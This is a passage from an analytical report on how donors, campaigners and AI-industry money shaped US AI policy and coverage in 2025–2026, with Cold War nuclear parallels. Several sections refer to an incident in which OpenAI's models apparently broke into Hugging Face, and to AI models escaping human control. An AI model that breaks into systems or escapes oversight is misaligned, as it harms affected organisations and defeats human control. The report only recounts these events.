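The most ambitious proposal to follow the warnings is a bill from Sanders and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Mowshowitz says that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* persuaded Casar that AI could cause human extinction, which prepared him to react when the incidents happened. If Mowshowitz is right, a book by two employees of a donor-funded institute led to a bill in Congress in about a year. The public record of Casar's actions in 2026 only partly supports this account.

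| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | Casar objects to the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic to allow mass surveillance and AI-controlled drones |
| July | OpenAI admits the Hugging Face break-in, and Casar demands a hearing |
| 12 August | Casar describes an AI plan that focuses on privacy and surveillance |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
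| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 9 September | Casar uses Coxon's warning to press for the ban |
| 15 September | Both men speak at the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly |
| 23 September | They unveil the bill |

Coxon can't have prompted the bill, since its sponsors announced it five days before he resigned. He may have won it more attention.

Casar was already worried about AI in February, but his concerns then were civil liberties and war, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *‘Flashing Red Siren… Congress Must Act’*. His plan in August still centred on personal freedom, according to Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push* (2026). If the book had already convinced him that AI might kill everyone, it is odd that he led with data privacy three weeks before proposing the ban. One aim of the plan was to find Republican allies, and he may have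 thought that would be easier on privacy.

Casar himself explained the bill by pointing to the constant news of AI models escaping human control, as quoted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. The claim that the book influenced him is still plausible, since politicians don't always name the books that influenced them and a recent break-in is a more persuasive reason to give on television. But it is unconfirmed, and Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to the book's authors, doesn't say how he knows about it.

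The evidence that Sanders had contact with the campaigners is firmer. He made the video with Ladish months before the break-in, and in June he was quoting Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on the danger. But in his announcement on 3 September he cited the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Most likely, campaigners familiarised him with the idea of superintelligence and the incidents gave him an occasion to act on it.

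Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* goes much further than a pause letter. It would ban any AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Development of advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The government would also have to seek agreements with other countries.

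The bill has not become law. The day before its sponsors unveiled it, Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He went on to say that government documents should replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* presented as evidence that he didn't know the word had a special meaning.

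Democrats are also divided. Representative Lori Trahan and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte have a more moderate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government pause the release of risky models but would override some state laws. At the Pro-Human Assembly, Trahan asked for "a long sequence of small correct decisions", according to The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, while Casar won loud applause for backing a ban. Work on several of the competing bills began before Coxon resigned. Trahan and Obernolte revised theirs in late July, and Senate leaders were already writing another on catastrophic risks.

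### How much the campaigns contributed

The changes after the events of 2026 were much larger than those after the campaigns of 2025. Coxon's post had about 125 million views, more than 20 times as many as the trailer for *The AI Doc*, although X and YouTube count views differently. Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but at a meeting in Washington after the resignation, about six members of Congress came by to ask him basic questions, such as how much time was left. If Shor is right, salience rose as much in one week as in a year that included nearly all the publicity for the book, the Statement on Superintelligence and the first weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

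In 2022, when Hubinger worked for a little-known non-profit, he gave a talk predicting that an AI system would murder people once it believed it could. Few people noticed. A similar warning from him in September 2026 had tens of millions of views, according to Reporter.gr's *AI*, which draws on the Washington Post. The speaker and the message were much the same, so the difference in attention must come from his new position, the recent incidents, the progress of the technology or a more worried public. Sara Hooker, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the Post that such predictions had circulated for years and now coincided with growing public unease about AI.

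Donors had reason to pay for publicity rather than wait for an accident, because people need someone to explain what an incident means. Most participants in Engagious' August sessions hadn't heard of the Hugging Face break-in, although members of Congress had and some were already demanding hearings. The wider public seems to have paid attention only when a person with inside knowledge said what the incidents might lead to.

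Many of those insiders came from the movement that donors had funded. Researchers with ties to it founded OpenAI and Anthropic, and Hubinger spent his early career at a non-profit. Senator Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks questioned whether Coxon had coordinated with campaign groups. Coxon said the decision was his own, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Even if he acted alone, researchers can't treat insiders and funded publicity as separate causes and divide the effect between them.

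Donors had also funded much of the expertise that politicians later drew on. The witnesses at a Senate hearing on rogue AI included the president of METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Daniel Kokotajlo, known for forecasting rapid AI progress. According to a viewer's account that Mowshowitz published, every senator there already knew the details of the Hugging Face incident, and both parties took seriously the danger of AI that improves itself. Reporters turned to Soares to explain how AI could kill everyone, as in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. They also interviewed critics such as Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which public-interest AI funders support. She told Scripps that scientific claims have to be open to disproof.

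Ordinary experience of AI is the hardest influence to isolate. The New Republic's *Protecting Workers From AI Is Easier Said Than Done* reports that lawmakers who introduced a bill on AI and jobs said they were acting on what constituents had told them. People who fear for their jobs may be more willing to believe that AI companies are reckless in other ways, so the unease Hooker described may partly be about work. None of the polls followed the same people for long enough to test this.

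Nobody can test what would have happened in the summer of 2026 without the book or without the break-in, but researchers could narrow down the plausible explanations. They could ask the members of Congress who attended Soares's meeting, and their staff, when they first took the danger seriously and what they had read or heard by then. Early drafts of the ban would show whether work on it began before or after 21 July, when OpenAI admitted what its models had done. An earlier start would make Mowshowitz's account of the book more believable. If the work began later, the incident would look like the main cause of the bill, though perhaps not of Casar's willingness to write it.

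## Who pays for the warnings and who pays for the replies

Much of what people hear about AI comes from news stories, advertisements and social media posts, and donors with a view on AI sometimes pay for these. Readers then have a reason to ask what the donor stands to gain, whether the donor could change the message, and whether the audience could find out who paid, though the funding doesn't make a claim false. These questions apply equally to donors who worry about AI and to the companies and investors who respond to their warnings.

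### How a grant becomes a news story

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism began in 2022 and has pledged to spend $10 million on coverage by the end of 2027. Its fellowships place early-career reporters in newsrooms for several months. Bloomberg, Time, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and NBC News have hosted fellows, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

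Coefficient Giving makes a grant to Tarbell, which chooses a reporter and pays the salary. A newsroom takes the reporter on, and its own editors supervise the work and publish it under the newsroom's name.

Tarbell also pays established journalists to report particular stories. The Tarbell Center's *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts* offers $1,000 to $15,000 for work on current and future harms from the most advanced models, the inner workings of AI companies, and lobbying. Most of the money goes to written journalism, but according to Creative Writing News, grants can also fund podcasts or short documentaries that meet journalistic standards.

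Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists 11 donors. Coefficient Giving is the largest. The Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund have each given between $100,000 and $1 million.

Tarbell says it never directs coverage, assignments or angles, and its donors have no editorial control, according to the organisation. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company told Tani that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors, though none would discuss the arrangements on the record.

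Tarbell publishes Transformer, an outlet that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars funders from choosing or reviewing stories and promises to disclose the relationship when a story is about a funder. Staff can't own shares in companies they cover. Transformer also discloses its view that AI may soon transform society and could pose very large risks.

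### Whether Tarbell buys alarming coverage

In November 2025 the Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, reviewed the fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. Examples in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* include deepfakes, cheating, chatbots that might encourage self-harm, and models that mislead their users. The newspaper also found a handful of stories about useful applications of AI.

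The review didn't compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, who may write about the same things. The Washington Examiner notes that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives every newsroom a reason to run them. Many of its examples are also about present harms, so if Tarbell's donors were trying to buy stories about extinction, much of the coverage was about other subjects.

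The blogger Stephen Downes argues more persuasively that Tarbell has already exercised its influence once it has chosen its fellows. A funder that can choose who writes a story doesn't need to edit it. Tarbell says it selects fellows for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideology. But reporters who apply are probably more worried about AI than the average reporter, and the subjects Tarbell lists for its story grants lean towards harm and wrongdoing.

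Experienced outsiders, including Sharon Weinberger of the Wall Street Journal and Casey Newton, the founder of the newsletter Platformer, help to choose Tarbell's story grants. However, the panel of independent judges has also included Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, an outlet that Tarbell publishes.

Reporters who come free to a newsroom also increase the amount of coverage. NBC News took on its Tarbell fellow a month before announcing major layoffs in October 2025. A newsroom about to cut staff might not have paid for an AI reporter itself.

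That fellow wrote the story that caused the most trouble. It reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed documents from at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. The Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's donors, appeared in the story. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who was paying the reporter, and NBC then added a disclosure.

OpenAI's complaint was fair, because readers should have known about the connection from the start. But the company doesn't deny sending subpoenas, so that part of the story doesn't depend on trusting the reporter. It is harder to know whether NBC would have covered the subject without a fellow.

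Tani works for Semafor, which briefly had a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. He thought Tarbell's fellows had produced legitimate scoops, and noted that some of their work was positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He still advised editors to think twice about accepting reporters paid by an outside organisation with a point of view. A leading specialist in the ethics of non-profit media declined to give him an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

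Donors can also support a whole publication. The Argument received $1 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2025 for journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth, and later published a positive review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Because the grant was for other subjects, the review is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy bought favourable coverage, but its readers would still want to know about the grant.

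Technology companies and their owners can go further and buy the publication. Futrelle (2026) complains in *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination* that they do. Buying it lets them replace the editor, whereas Tarbell can only choose a junior reporter who works for another organisation's editor.

### The charge that donors manufactured the fear of AI

The broadest accusation came in November 2025 from David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI. He wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex", funded by billionaires in the effective altruism movement, had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. He put the funding at $1 billion, a figure from the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose later total is nearly $3 billion.

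Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the donors' money had worked, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). In the poll, 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries also differ in their media, their economies and what their governments tell people about AI, and one poll can't separate those influences from the effect of the money.

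An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI has enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum share this view. The reply addresses the suggestion that the organisation opposes technology, but not the claim that its grants changed public opinion.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave a more useful reply when he told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If donors had manufactured public fear, people would probably fear mainly what the donors paid to publicise. His point is somewhat weaker because many voters now also think AI could threaten humanity, and Tarbell's fellows cover everyday harms too.

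Weiss-Blatt calls the network "top down", while Adelstein calls it fragmented. Weiss-Blatt's map includes hundreds of university laboratories, non-profits and blogs that use similar language. A few donors pay for much of this work, but that doesn't show that the recipients coordinate what they say.

Conservative outlets renewed the accusation in September 2026, in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, reported critics' claims of a coordinated campaign. Two days later Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, linked organisations that warn about AI to allies of Anthropic.

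In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the suggestion that the warnings are marketing for AI companies. He says the companies, especially Anthropic, discourage their staff from discussing extinction, which they would not do if they wanted to spread fear of it. This is a reasonable argument that the companies aren't running a campaign, but it doesn't rule out one run by donors, and Mowshowitz has himself reviewed grant applications for Tallinn's fund.

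Sacks also had interests of his own. He is a venture capitalist with close ties to Silicon Valley investors, many of whom would benefit from the light regulation he favours.

### The money on the other side

The best-known opponent of stricter AI rules is Leading the Future, a super PAC started in August 2025. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. They have to name their donors to the Federal Election Commission.

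Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, his wife Anna, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave the network $12.5 million in 2025, according to NOTUS. Those four gifts made up $50 million of the $50.3 million total. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reports that another $25 million came in during the first three months of 2026, all of it from Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm. The network depends on a few donors at least as heavily as the AI safety field does.

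Leading the Future supports friendly candidates in both parties through two affiliates, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. In April 2026 it said that the whole network had raised more than $140 million. Citation Needed, which tracks political spending, counts $75.1 million raised by the network's political committees. The difference may be pledges or money held elsewhere in the network, so the $140 million figure warrants the same caution that critics apply to the $3 billion figure for AI safety.

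Some of the network's money is much harder to trace. Its advocacy arm, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4) organisation, which can campaign on issues without naming its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes the group's launch that year and its plans for a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation. By August 2026 the group had about $50 million in cash, five times what Tarbell has pledged to spend on journalism. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) describes its plan to spend millions on advertising, research and local organising in favour of data centres, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

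Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

The other side has political committees too. Public First, a rival network that says it supports tighter regulation, received $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money went to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). A gift with that condition can still help fund campaigning, because it can cover a group's other costs and free other donors' money for elections.

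In CNBC's comparison of election filings up to 20 October 2026, groups calling for stronger safeguards spent slightly more than the other side. UA.News gives the figures in *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

| Spending on congressional elections | Leading the Future network | Groups that want stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
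| General election | About $8 million | $6.9 million |
| **Total** | **About $34 million** | **$39 million** |

Because American foundations can't legally support candidates, the contest over election spending on AI is mostly between companies, investors and rich individuals. Part of the industry is paying for the campaign for stricter rules, so the dispute is not simply between poor charities and a rich industry.

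The costliest contest between the two sides was a Democratic primary in New York. Think Big, part of the Leading the Future network, spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who wrote a state bill on AI safety, and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost by four points. In the November general election, however, the candidate the network backed most heavily, a Republican senator in South Carolina, lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

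Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry, but Republicans did badly across the country, so the defeats are weak evidence of AI's effect on the races. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that Leading the Future had also supported dozens of winners, mostly in safe seats, and that Brockman backed out of giving the network another $25 million in September.

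The most troubling accusation against the industry's side concerns social media accounts that hid their purpose. *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston, links the super PAC to several accounts that mocked its opponents with lewd and offensive memes. One of them, "Doomers are dumb", appeared on X ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers in July 2025. It posted ordinary jokes at first, then switched to posting constantly about AI in October, around the time Build American AI began campaigning publicly. It often argued with "Jonathan Doomer", a self-described AI sceptic who had started posting about AI on the same day.

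The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove who ran the accounts or paid for them. One of the two writers, Tyler Johnston, shares his name with the founder of the Midas Project, a non-profit that OpenAI subpoenaed. If he is the same person, he has a reason to dislike OpenAI's allies, and readers should know that too. If the accusation is true, the accounts were worse than a news story that disclosed its funding, because people who saw the argument couldn't know that one side might be posting as both.

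### Subpoenas and official inquiries

OpenAI sent its subpoenas while it was in court with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. One went to Encode, a small non-profit that works on AI policy and had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. The San Francisco Standard's *OpenAI thinks its critics are funded by billionaires* (2025) reports that a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin. OpenAI wanted any documents about Musk's role in founding Encode, and any messages between Encode, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, but Calvin said there were none.

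OpenAI's Jason Kwon defended the subpoenas as a way to preserve evidence and uncover ties to competitors, and said using a sheriff was standard procedure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. A company may reasonably ask whether a rival is paying its opponents, but the Midas Project says OpenAI also demanded the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers, which goes well beyond asking who its donors are. A small charity has to spend time and money on lawyers to answer such a demand even if it has nothing to hide, and that prospect may discourage other groups from criticising the company.

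OpenAI had better grounds to suspect the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, which helped write a California bill that would have blocked the company's conversion. The coalition doesn't publish its members or funders. Its president was a self-employed lawyer and test tutor in New York with no apparent record of political work, and its website didn't mention him. OpenAI also noted that he rented a home from a company called Tesla Place, which is very weak evidence of a link to Musk.

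A founding member told The San Francisco Standard that the coalition stays anonymous because its members are terrified of retaliation from OpenAI. The subpoenas make that fear easier to understand, but the public still can't tell whether a competitor pays for the coalition. The coalition could let an independent auditor inspect its accounts and report whether any competitor funds it, without publishing anyone's name.

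Politicians have also asked who pays AI safety groups. In late 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, should have registered as a foreign agent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) says the centre had lobbied American officials and helped host a conference on AI policy in San Francisco. The centre denied wrongdoing, according to Digital Watch's *Senator Cruz questions foreign influence on US AI policy*.

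Cruz also opened an investigation into a programme that lets non-profits and universities lend staff to federal agencies while paying their salaries. In the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, he objected that Moskovitz was paying for fellows in AI roles at the National Security Council and two government departments. Agencies didn't have to report these placements, which is a gap in disclosure regardless of the quality of the fellows' advice.

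Two similar-looking inquiries from 2026 concern other groups, so they are not evidence against the organisations that warn about extinction. In July six Republican members of Congress asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on the AI debate. Their letter, published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026), concerns alleged Chinese links to opponents of AI infrastructure and names no AI safety charity. NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties* reports that the chair of the House Ways and Means Committee wants the Treasury to remove the tax exemption of non-profits that he says take Chinese money and organise protests against data centres.

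### Donors with shares in AI companies

The most serious conflict of interest comes from Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. He took part in its first large funding round in 2021, and his philanthropy funds groups that want rules Anthropic might meet more easily than its competitors. Critics therefore suspect the warnings are meant to raise the value of his shares.

Moskovitz and Tuna's concern about AI can't have begun with their shares in Anthropic. They gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute about a decade ago, and Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Owning shares could still influence which rules a donor prefers.

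Tuna told Forbes India that they moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in early 2025 partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They own no part of OpenAI, but their philanthropy still gains if Anthropic does well.

That gain was small compared with what they already had. Forbes India put the stake at about $500 million in November 2025, when Moskovitz had $11 billion and their foundation held roughly another $10 billion. If new rules had raised Anthropic's value by a fifth, the non-profit would have gained $100 million, or about half a percent of that $21 billion. If the non-profit has kept the stake, it is probably worth several times as much now that Anthropic has gone public. That would make the conflict of interest larger, though selling the shares would remove it.

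The accusation also fits some grantees better than others. Groups that want rules Anthropic already supports deserve closer scrutiny than groups that want to ban superintelligence, because a ban could destroy much of Anthropic's value.

Redwood Research is an example of how a possible conflict of interest can matter less in practice. Its largest known donor is Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have a stake in OpenAI's rival. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from the non-profit METR spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the incident, according to Stan. But OpenAI had invited Redwood in, and METR worked on the same investigation, so Redwood would have had trouble exaggerating the company's mistakes unnoticed.

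By the same test, the donors to Leading the Future have a more direct conflict. Brockman helps to run OpenAI, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, so both could profit from the rules they are paying to influence. The OpenAI Foundation also has a conflict, because nearly all of its wealth is in OpenAI shares. By comparison, Anthropic shares made up only a few percent of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth in 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that charity leaders doubt the foundation's independence from OpenAI.

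Funders can have personal ties to AI companies as well as shares in them. Holden Karnofsky was engaged to a future co-founder of Anthropic while he ran Open Philanthropy, and transferring stock could not have removed that connection. Berger told Semafor that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but outsiders can judge this better from its grants to groups that criticise the company.

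### What disclosure, varied funders and firewalls can repair

Disclosure lets other people check who is paying. Reporters could name Leading the Future's donors and count its spending because the law requires it to file reports. They can't do the same for Build American AI. But disclosure depends on somebody noticing the funding connection, and NBC added a disclosure to its fellow's story only after OpenAI complained.

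An accurate disclosure can also leave readers knowing very little. Someone who sees that the Tarbell Center supported a story would have to look up Tarbell's donors, and then what those donors own, to learn that the largest one has a link to Anthropic. In a story about OpenAI or Anthropic, the disclosure could include that link in one more sentence.

Varied funding makes it easier for an organisation to refuse a donor's demands. The American Journalism Project's *Gift Acceptance Policy* welcomes money from individuals, foundations and companies, and says that journalism needs independence "both real and perceived". Tarbell's 11 donors give it some protection, since losing one may not cost it much. But at least six of them come from the AI safety or effective altruism communities, and annoying that whole group could cost it far more. A twelfth donor would add more to Tarbell's independence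 if they had no particular fear of human extinction from AI.

Non-profit news outlets normally have firewalls, rules that keep donors out of editorial decisions. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* uses standard wording from the Institute for Nonprofit News, under which an outlet keeps full authority over its content and gives donors no right to review it. Tarbell makes similar promises, which protect a story once a reporter has started work but don't cover the choice of reporter or subject. Tarbell could reduce that problem by letting host newsrooms pick their own fellows from all qualified applicants, and by keeping its employees off the panel that judges story grants.

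Tarbell's fellows have criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI, which is some evidence that its firewall works, but a few examples can't rule out a general slant. To test for one, a researcher could collect AI stories from newsrooms that hosted fellows, remove the bylines, and ask people with different views on AI to rate how alarming and how accurate each story is. If fellows' stories were more alarming than their colleagues' but just as accurate, Tarbell would be changing which true stories people read. If they were also less accurate, the critics would have a much stronger case.

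## Philanthropy and the public debate on nuclear weapons

During the Cold War, donors paid for public warnings and quiet expert work on nuclear weapons. Historians have since read many of the participants' letters and compared their recollections, but nobody can yet do the same properly for AI.

### Cyrus Eaton and the Pugwash conferences

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, which Albert Einstein had also signed, calling on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of thermonuclear weapons. A few days later Cyrus Eaton, a steel, coal and railway industrialist, offered to pay for the meeting if it was held at his lodge in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Sachse (2020), in *Patronage Impossible*, recounts that Russell's group turned down both Eaton and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, who wanted the scientists to meet in Monte Carlo. The group planned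 to meet in New Delhi instead, but the Suez crisis disrupted travel and they went back to Eaton.

The first Pugwash conference took place in July 1957. The Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* counts 22 participants from ten countries, including seven Americans and three Soviets. The organisers left a 23rd participant, a left-leaning Australian physicist, out of the official count to make the meeting look more centrist.

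Eaton alone paid for this conference and the next one, held in Quebec in March 1958. His total spending is unclear. For the third conference, in Austria, the organisers used public money but needed donations for the Americans' travel, and Eaton gave $10,000 of the $24,000 they raised. His office staff also provided valuable help, typing nearly 1,000 pages at the Quebec meeting and later sending a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists. When the organisers held a conference without his staff in 1959, the physicist Joseph Rotblat thought it less effective, probably because of poor organisation.

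Eaton funded private conferences where scientists from both sides of the Cold War spoke for themselves, so they could explore an idea without committing their governments to it. By 1961 senior scientific advisers to President Kennedy were taking part. Historians give the conferences some credit for later arms control agreements, but it is hard to say how much they contributed, because governments negotiated the agreements and had other sources of advice.

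Unlike the scientists, Eaton didn't want to keep a low profile. He called for friendship with the Soviet Union, compared the FBI to the Gestapo on television, and talked about the conferences as part of his own campaign. In 1960 three American members announced in a public letter that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor decided their content, and that in future he could attend only as a guest. They were right that he didn't write the manifesto or set the agenda. But he had been holding informal retreats at Pugwash since 1955, and the scientists' meetings closely followed their pattern.

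Eaton's support also made it harder to find other donors. The Ford Foundation refused to fund a later conference, partly because it considered Pugwash too political and partly because it thought Eaton was already paying enough. AI safety groups that depend on Coefficient Giving could have the same problem if other foundations assume these groups don't need the money.

### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could darken the sky for weeks. Five American scientists then estimated how much the Earth would cool. One of them was Carl Sagan, an astronomer famous for his television series *Cosmos*. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war would lower the average land temperature in the Northern Hemisphere to about −23°C within three weeks. They estimated that even 100 megatons exploded over cities would bring two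 months of frost.

Foundations helped bring the idea of nuclear winter to the public, but there is little evidence about which ones. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile blog post, names the Rockefeller Family Fund and says its head, Robert Scrivner, convened about two dozen foundations. The cost of the publicity is better documented. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) cites an interview in which the chairman of the public relations firm Porter Novelli said the campaign cost $100,000.

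The organisers hired the firm in April 1983. That month, almost 100 scientists examined the findings at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983). On 30 October, Sagan described the results in *Parade*, a Sunday magazine that more than 10 million Americans received. A conference in Washington began the next day, and Soviet scientists joined by satellite. The journal *Science* published the study on 23 December, almost eight weeks after the magazine article.

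*Reason* complained that the scientists had launched a publicity campaign before publishing their study. The complaint is only partly fair, because many experts had already reviewed the work. However, the organisers had arranged that review themselves, and outsiders who read the magazine article couldn't check the calculations until December. Delaying the article by eight weeks would have removed the objection with very little downside.

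Sagan also drew policy conclusions from the science. In *Parade* he urged readers to write to the American and Soviet leaders, and in *Foreign Affairs* he argued for cutting the world's arsenals to fewer than 1,000 weapons. Three of his co-authors worked for NASA, where people feared political reprisals, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. Sagan, a professor at Cornell, became the public face of the nuclear winter theory, which gave people who disliked his politics another reason to doubt it.

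Some of their doubts were justified. The scientists assumed in their model that smoke would spread evenly over the whole hemisphere at once, and they left out the oceans, which hold a lot of heat. Reason listed these faults while calling the study "a brilliant tour-de-force". In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more realistic model and found much milder cooling, which some people called a nuclear autumn.

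Research continued after the estimates were revised. A 2019 study listed by Rutgers University used two modern climate models and found that a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could still bring freezing summers to much of the Northern Hemisphere. The first estimates were therefore too confident and in some respects too high, but they described a real danger.

Opponents treated the revision as a refutation. According to bleu255's *1986 The National Interest fall issue with Russell Seitz*, the Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank, partly funded an article that accused Sagan's team of presenting conjecture as fact. Both sides of the dispute therefore had donors with political aims. Nobody seems to have measured whether the public trusted scientists less afterwards, but critics were still citing the episode as an example of scientific hype more than 30 years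 later.

The effect on public opinion is also uncertain. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, finds that Americans' fear that a nuclear war was coming had peaked in 1982 and kept falling after the campaign, even though 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, in November 1983. However, Sagan was arguing that a war would be worse than people thought, and someone could accept this without thinking war more likely. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation* credits him with changing the debate about whether anyone could win a nuclear war. That is closer to his aim, but the claim is a judgement rather than a measured effect.

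Powell also describes a 1986 study of American high school students. Those who often worried about nuclear war tended to be more interested in politics, while those who thought annihilation was likely tended to be less interested. The study doesn't prove that despair made students lose interest in politics, since unhappy students may have been more prone to both despair and political disengagement. But a donor who funds a warning about extinction should want to know whether it causes worry or despair.

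### The nuclear freeze

Supporters of a nuclear freeze wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The arms control researcher Randall Forsberg helped found the movement, which won support from churches and trade unions and held an enormous rally in New York in June 1982.

The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Give Peace a Grant*, from an association of mainly conservative donors, puts a handful of rich backers "at the heart" of the movement. Its own figures only weakly support this claim. The Ford Foundation, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the Rockefeller Family Fund spent about $7 million on anti-nuclear groups between 1974 and 1982, or less than $800,000 a year, and most of those years came before the movement's first rally in 1981. The Ploughshares Fund, which pooled donations for peace groups, also began in 1981,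 but it took more than three decades to give away $100 million. Joan Kroc, the heiress to the McDonald's fortune, spent millions on disarmament advertisements and other advocacy in 1985, after the movement had peaked.

Another foundation began funding disarmament later still. According to JMF's *Disarmament Grantmaking*, it gave $16.5 million between 1987 and 2001, and its early grants supported Forsberg's institute. Many local groups needed little money. Even in 1988, half of the smaller American peace groups in one sample spent less than $6,250 a year. Foundations helped build some of the organisations behind the freeze and later kept some of its experts employed, but the timing and size of their grants make it unlikely that they created the movement.

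The two governments never agreed to a freeze. The Democrats included the idea in their 1984 platform and lost the presidential election heavily. But *Nuclear Freeze campaign* recounts that the Reagan administration took the movement seriously enough to plan what one official called "a huge effort" against it. The same account quotes the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev as saying that his new approach to foreign policy had absorbed the demands of scientists, the public and antiwar groups.

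Historians disagree about how much the freeze movement contributed to the arms reductions of the late 1980s. Some argue that Reagan already wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and needed no pressure to negotiate, while others think the largest peace movement in American history forced him to. Gorbachev's statement is evidence of the movement's influence, though he also had a diplomatic reason to praise Western campaigners. Donors deserve only part of whatever credit the movement is due.

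### Carnegie and the Nunn–Lugar programme

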